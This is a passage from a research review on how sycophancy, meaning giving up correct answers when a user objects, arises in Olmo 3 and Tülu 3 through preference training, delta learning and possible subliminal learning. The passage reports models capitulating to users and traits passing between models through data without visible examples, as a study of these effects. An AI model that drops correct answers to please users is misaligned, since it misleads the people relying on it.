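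They then left the data alone and changed the objective. They found a direction in the SFT checkpoint's activations that represents sycophancy, and trained with

loss = DPO loss + λ × average (contribution of the direction to the preference margin)²,

where the margin measures how strongly the model favors the chosen response and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the best way of estimating the contribution, sycophancy stayed near the SFT level while scores on six benchmarks stayed near those of ordinary DPO. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Dropping pairs, by contrast, reduced sycophancy only at about the same cost in performance as lowering the learning rate.

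This result helps answer a question the label swap left open, which is whether improving the model's answers required capitulation. Blank and colleagues describe sycophancy as "a feature of the method itself", because it grew with the amount of data much as success at learning the preferences did. If the improvement required capitulation, blocking capitulation should have reduced the improvement. Fel and colleagues largely separated the two, which supports the view that capitulation was a side effect.

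### Delta learning

The method behind the Qwen pairs comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two responses, even when both are worse than what it already writes. The paper's clearest experiment used a harmless habit, the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 such sections before training.

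| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections made it write fewer sections, as expected, but training it with DPO to prefer three sections over two made it turn nearly every word into a heading. The DPO run in which both responses had the same number of sections is a neutral baseline, because it keeps the training but removes the difference in the trait. The number of sections hardly changed in that run, so DPO alone does not explain the other results.

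Delta learning also works for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT model to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model matched the released Tülu 3 model on a set of 11 benchmarks, although the developers of the released model had used much stronger models to write and judge the responses.

Delta learning could explain how Olmo 3 became more sycophantic than its teachers. Qwen3-32B capitulated only 13.6% of the time, about as often as the SFT checkpoint, yet the student trained on the Qwen pairs capitulated at least 35% of the time. If training pushes a model in the direction from the worse teacher to the better one, the model can go well past the better one. But the bold headings were visible in every pair, whereas the Qwen pairs contained no overt capitulation. Delta learning explains how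 a difference can grow, but not how the student could learn a difference that the responses don't show.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is a possible answer. In the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves cats. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining outputs becomes more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

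It is unclear whether this happens under Olmo 3's training conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The effect was usually strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% without it. The rate before training was 9%.

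Olmo 3's DPO trained all the model's weights, and the questions in Blank and colleagues' test looked little like the training prompts. If Nief and colleagues are right, subliminal learning of this kind is an unlikely explanation. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect after training all the weights, and between models with different starting weights, pretraining data and architectures. Most of its detailed experiments used small models with about 160 million parameters.

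Another difficulty is that the teachers were Qwen models and the student was not. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in both directions and found none. For example, an OLMo student named dogs 13.2% of the time after training on numbers from a dog-loving Qwen teacher, compared with 11.9% before.

These experiments used SFT on numbers, and preference data may behave differently. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used logit-linear selection to pick pairs from Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset. DPO on these pairs made several student models more sycophantic than DPO on random pairs did. Blank and colleagues obtained a similar result with that dataset, but not with the Qwen pairs. Preference data can therefore pass sycophancy between different models without containing obvious examples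 of it, but whether the same process explains Olmo 3 is uncertain.

The pairs may instead have taught Olmo 3 to do whatever the latest message asks, since Qwen3-32B probably follows instructions better than Qwen3-0.6B. Several of the 11 objections include an instruction, such as "Correct yourself immediately". If this explanation is right, capitulation should rise more after those objections than after equally forceful ones without an instruction. Hidden signals would then not be needed to explain the rise, and a judge checking only for agreement would miss the visible difference in instruction following that caused it.

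### Why other tests point to SFT

Blank and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' emphasis on pretraining and SFT, although both groups tested the same released checkpoints. Much of the disagreement disappears in an additional test by Blank and colleagues, in which the user names a specific wrong answer.

| Checkpoint | User only objects | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
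| Olmo 3 after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after its own DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO on Qwen responses | 27.0% | 59.7% |

Yang and colleagues' 92% figure compares the score after SFT with the score after preference training. For Olmo 3, the same calculation gives 101% when the user names an answer and 40% when the user only objects. Their SycEval test resembles the right-hand column, where DPO added almost nothing after SFT.

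Huang and Cai found that the final Olmo 3 7B Instruct model gave up its moral verdict somewhat less often than its base model did when a user stated the opposite opinion. This doesn't contradict the rise that Blank and colleagues found, because Huang and Cai measured a different form of the behavior, in which the user's opinion supplies an alternative, and their comparison begins before SFT.

The high starting rate only partly explains why DPO failed to raise the right-hand figures. Tülu 3 followed a named answer 71% of the time after SFT, which left room for an increase. DPO on responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B lowered this to 60% but more than doubled how often the model gave in to a bare objection. The two teachers differ in the same directions, with Qwen3-32B following a named answer slightly less often than Qwen3-0.6B (54% against 59%) but giving in to a bare objection far more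 often. This fits the idea that students learn the difference between their teachers, although Tülu 3's own DPO data lowered the right-hand figure by almost as much.

Tülu 3 also shows that preference training can increase or decrease capitulation depending on which models write the responses, so it is misleading to blame the training stage. Its developers generated responses with many strong models, had GPT-4o score them, and used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response. DPO on these pairs reduced capitulation from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues started from the same SFT checkpoint and kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, capitulation rose to 27%.

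### Swapping datasets between base models

The swaps so far start from an SFT checkpoint, so they can't show how much of a behavior comes from pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment. To test for anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

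They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu 2 and Flan, and repeated each combination with three seeds. They gave each model a profile of 32 bias scores, then checked whether the profiles were more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same dataset. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, it is

(*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*,

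where *a* is the average distance to the other models in its group and *b* is the average distance to the models in the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means that the groups overlap completely.

| How the models were grouped | Silhouette score | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
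| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The biases clustered by base model more than by dataset, and only the clustering by base model was statistically significant. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases.

However, the clusters are weak. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to one another than to models with the other base. When the researchers compared answers to individual scenarios, grouping by dataset also became significant, with a score of 0.034 against 0.066 for grouping by base model. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining text, so changing the base model changes several ingredients at once. The researchers chose this pair partly because fine-tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions, which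 made an effect of the base model easier to find.

Some biases changed considerably with the seed. Bias profiles averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A study with one seed could have mistaken some of the variation between seeds for an effect of the dataset.

Capitulation seems to follow the preference data more closely than these biases follow the instruction data. Blank and colleagues' results supply three of the four combinations needed for a similar comparison:

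| Starting checkpoint | Tülu 3 preference data | Olmo 3 preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT (11.4%) | 7.0% | 28.6% |
| Olmo 3 after SFT (12.5%) | not tested | 31.6% |

Changing the preference data changed Tülu 3's capitulation rate by about 22 points, while changing the starting checkpoint made a difference of only 3 points. Olmo 3's data increased the log-odds of capitulation by nearly the same amount in both models, 1.14 in Tülu 3 and 1.17 in Olmo 3. The two checkpoints came from different base models and SFT datasets but had similar starting rates of capitulation, so the comparison can't show how the same data would affect a model with a much higher or lower starting rate.

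These findings are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who studied different behaviors and did no preference training. A base model may influence a broad profile of biases while later training determines how the model handles objections.

### Costs and limits

Blank and colleagues could study only the Olmo and Tülu recipes because few developers release the necessary checkpoints and data. They trained only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested capitulation only on multiple-choice questions. Commercial models are larger and go through more rounds of training, so the same swap could have a different effect on them.

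Changing pretraining costs far more than repeating DPO. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on several bodies of text and then fine-tuning each version the same way to isolate the effect of the text, but they judged it too expensive. Changing the data after an intermediate checkpoint costs less, but it tests only the text that came later. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes running many pretraining experiments within a single training run. This spreads the cost, but the results are easy to interpret only if the experiments don't affect one another.

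Even perfect experiments may not give each ingredient a fixed share of the behavior. Suppose one SFT dataset produces a capitulation rate of 2% and another produces 12.5%, and that DPO multiplies the odds of capitulation by 3.2, roughly as it did in Olmo 3. DPO then raises 2% to 6%, and 12.5% to 31%. Switching from the first dataset to the second and adding DPO raises the rate by 29 points in total. DPO appears to contribute 19 of those points if the dataset is changed first, but only 4 if DPO is added first.

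On the log-odds scale, DPO's contribution in this example is the same in either order. Real ingredients may interact on that scale too, for instance if a preference dataset affects a model differently depending on the conversations used for SFT. One could start checking this for capitulation by training Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint on Tülu 3's preference data, the combination missing from the table.
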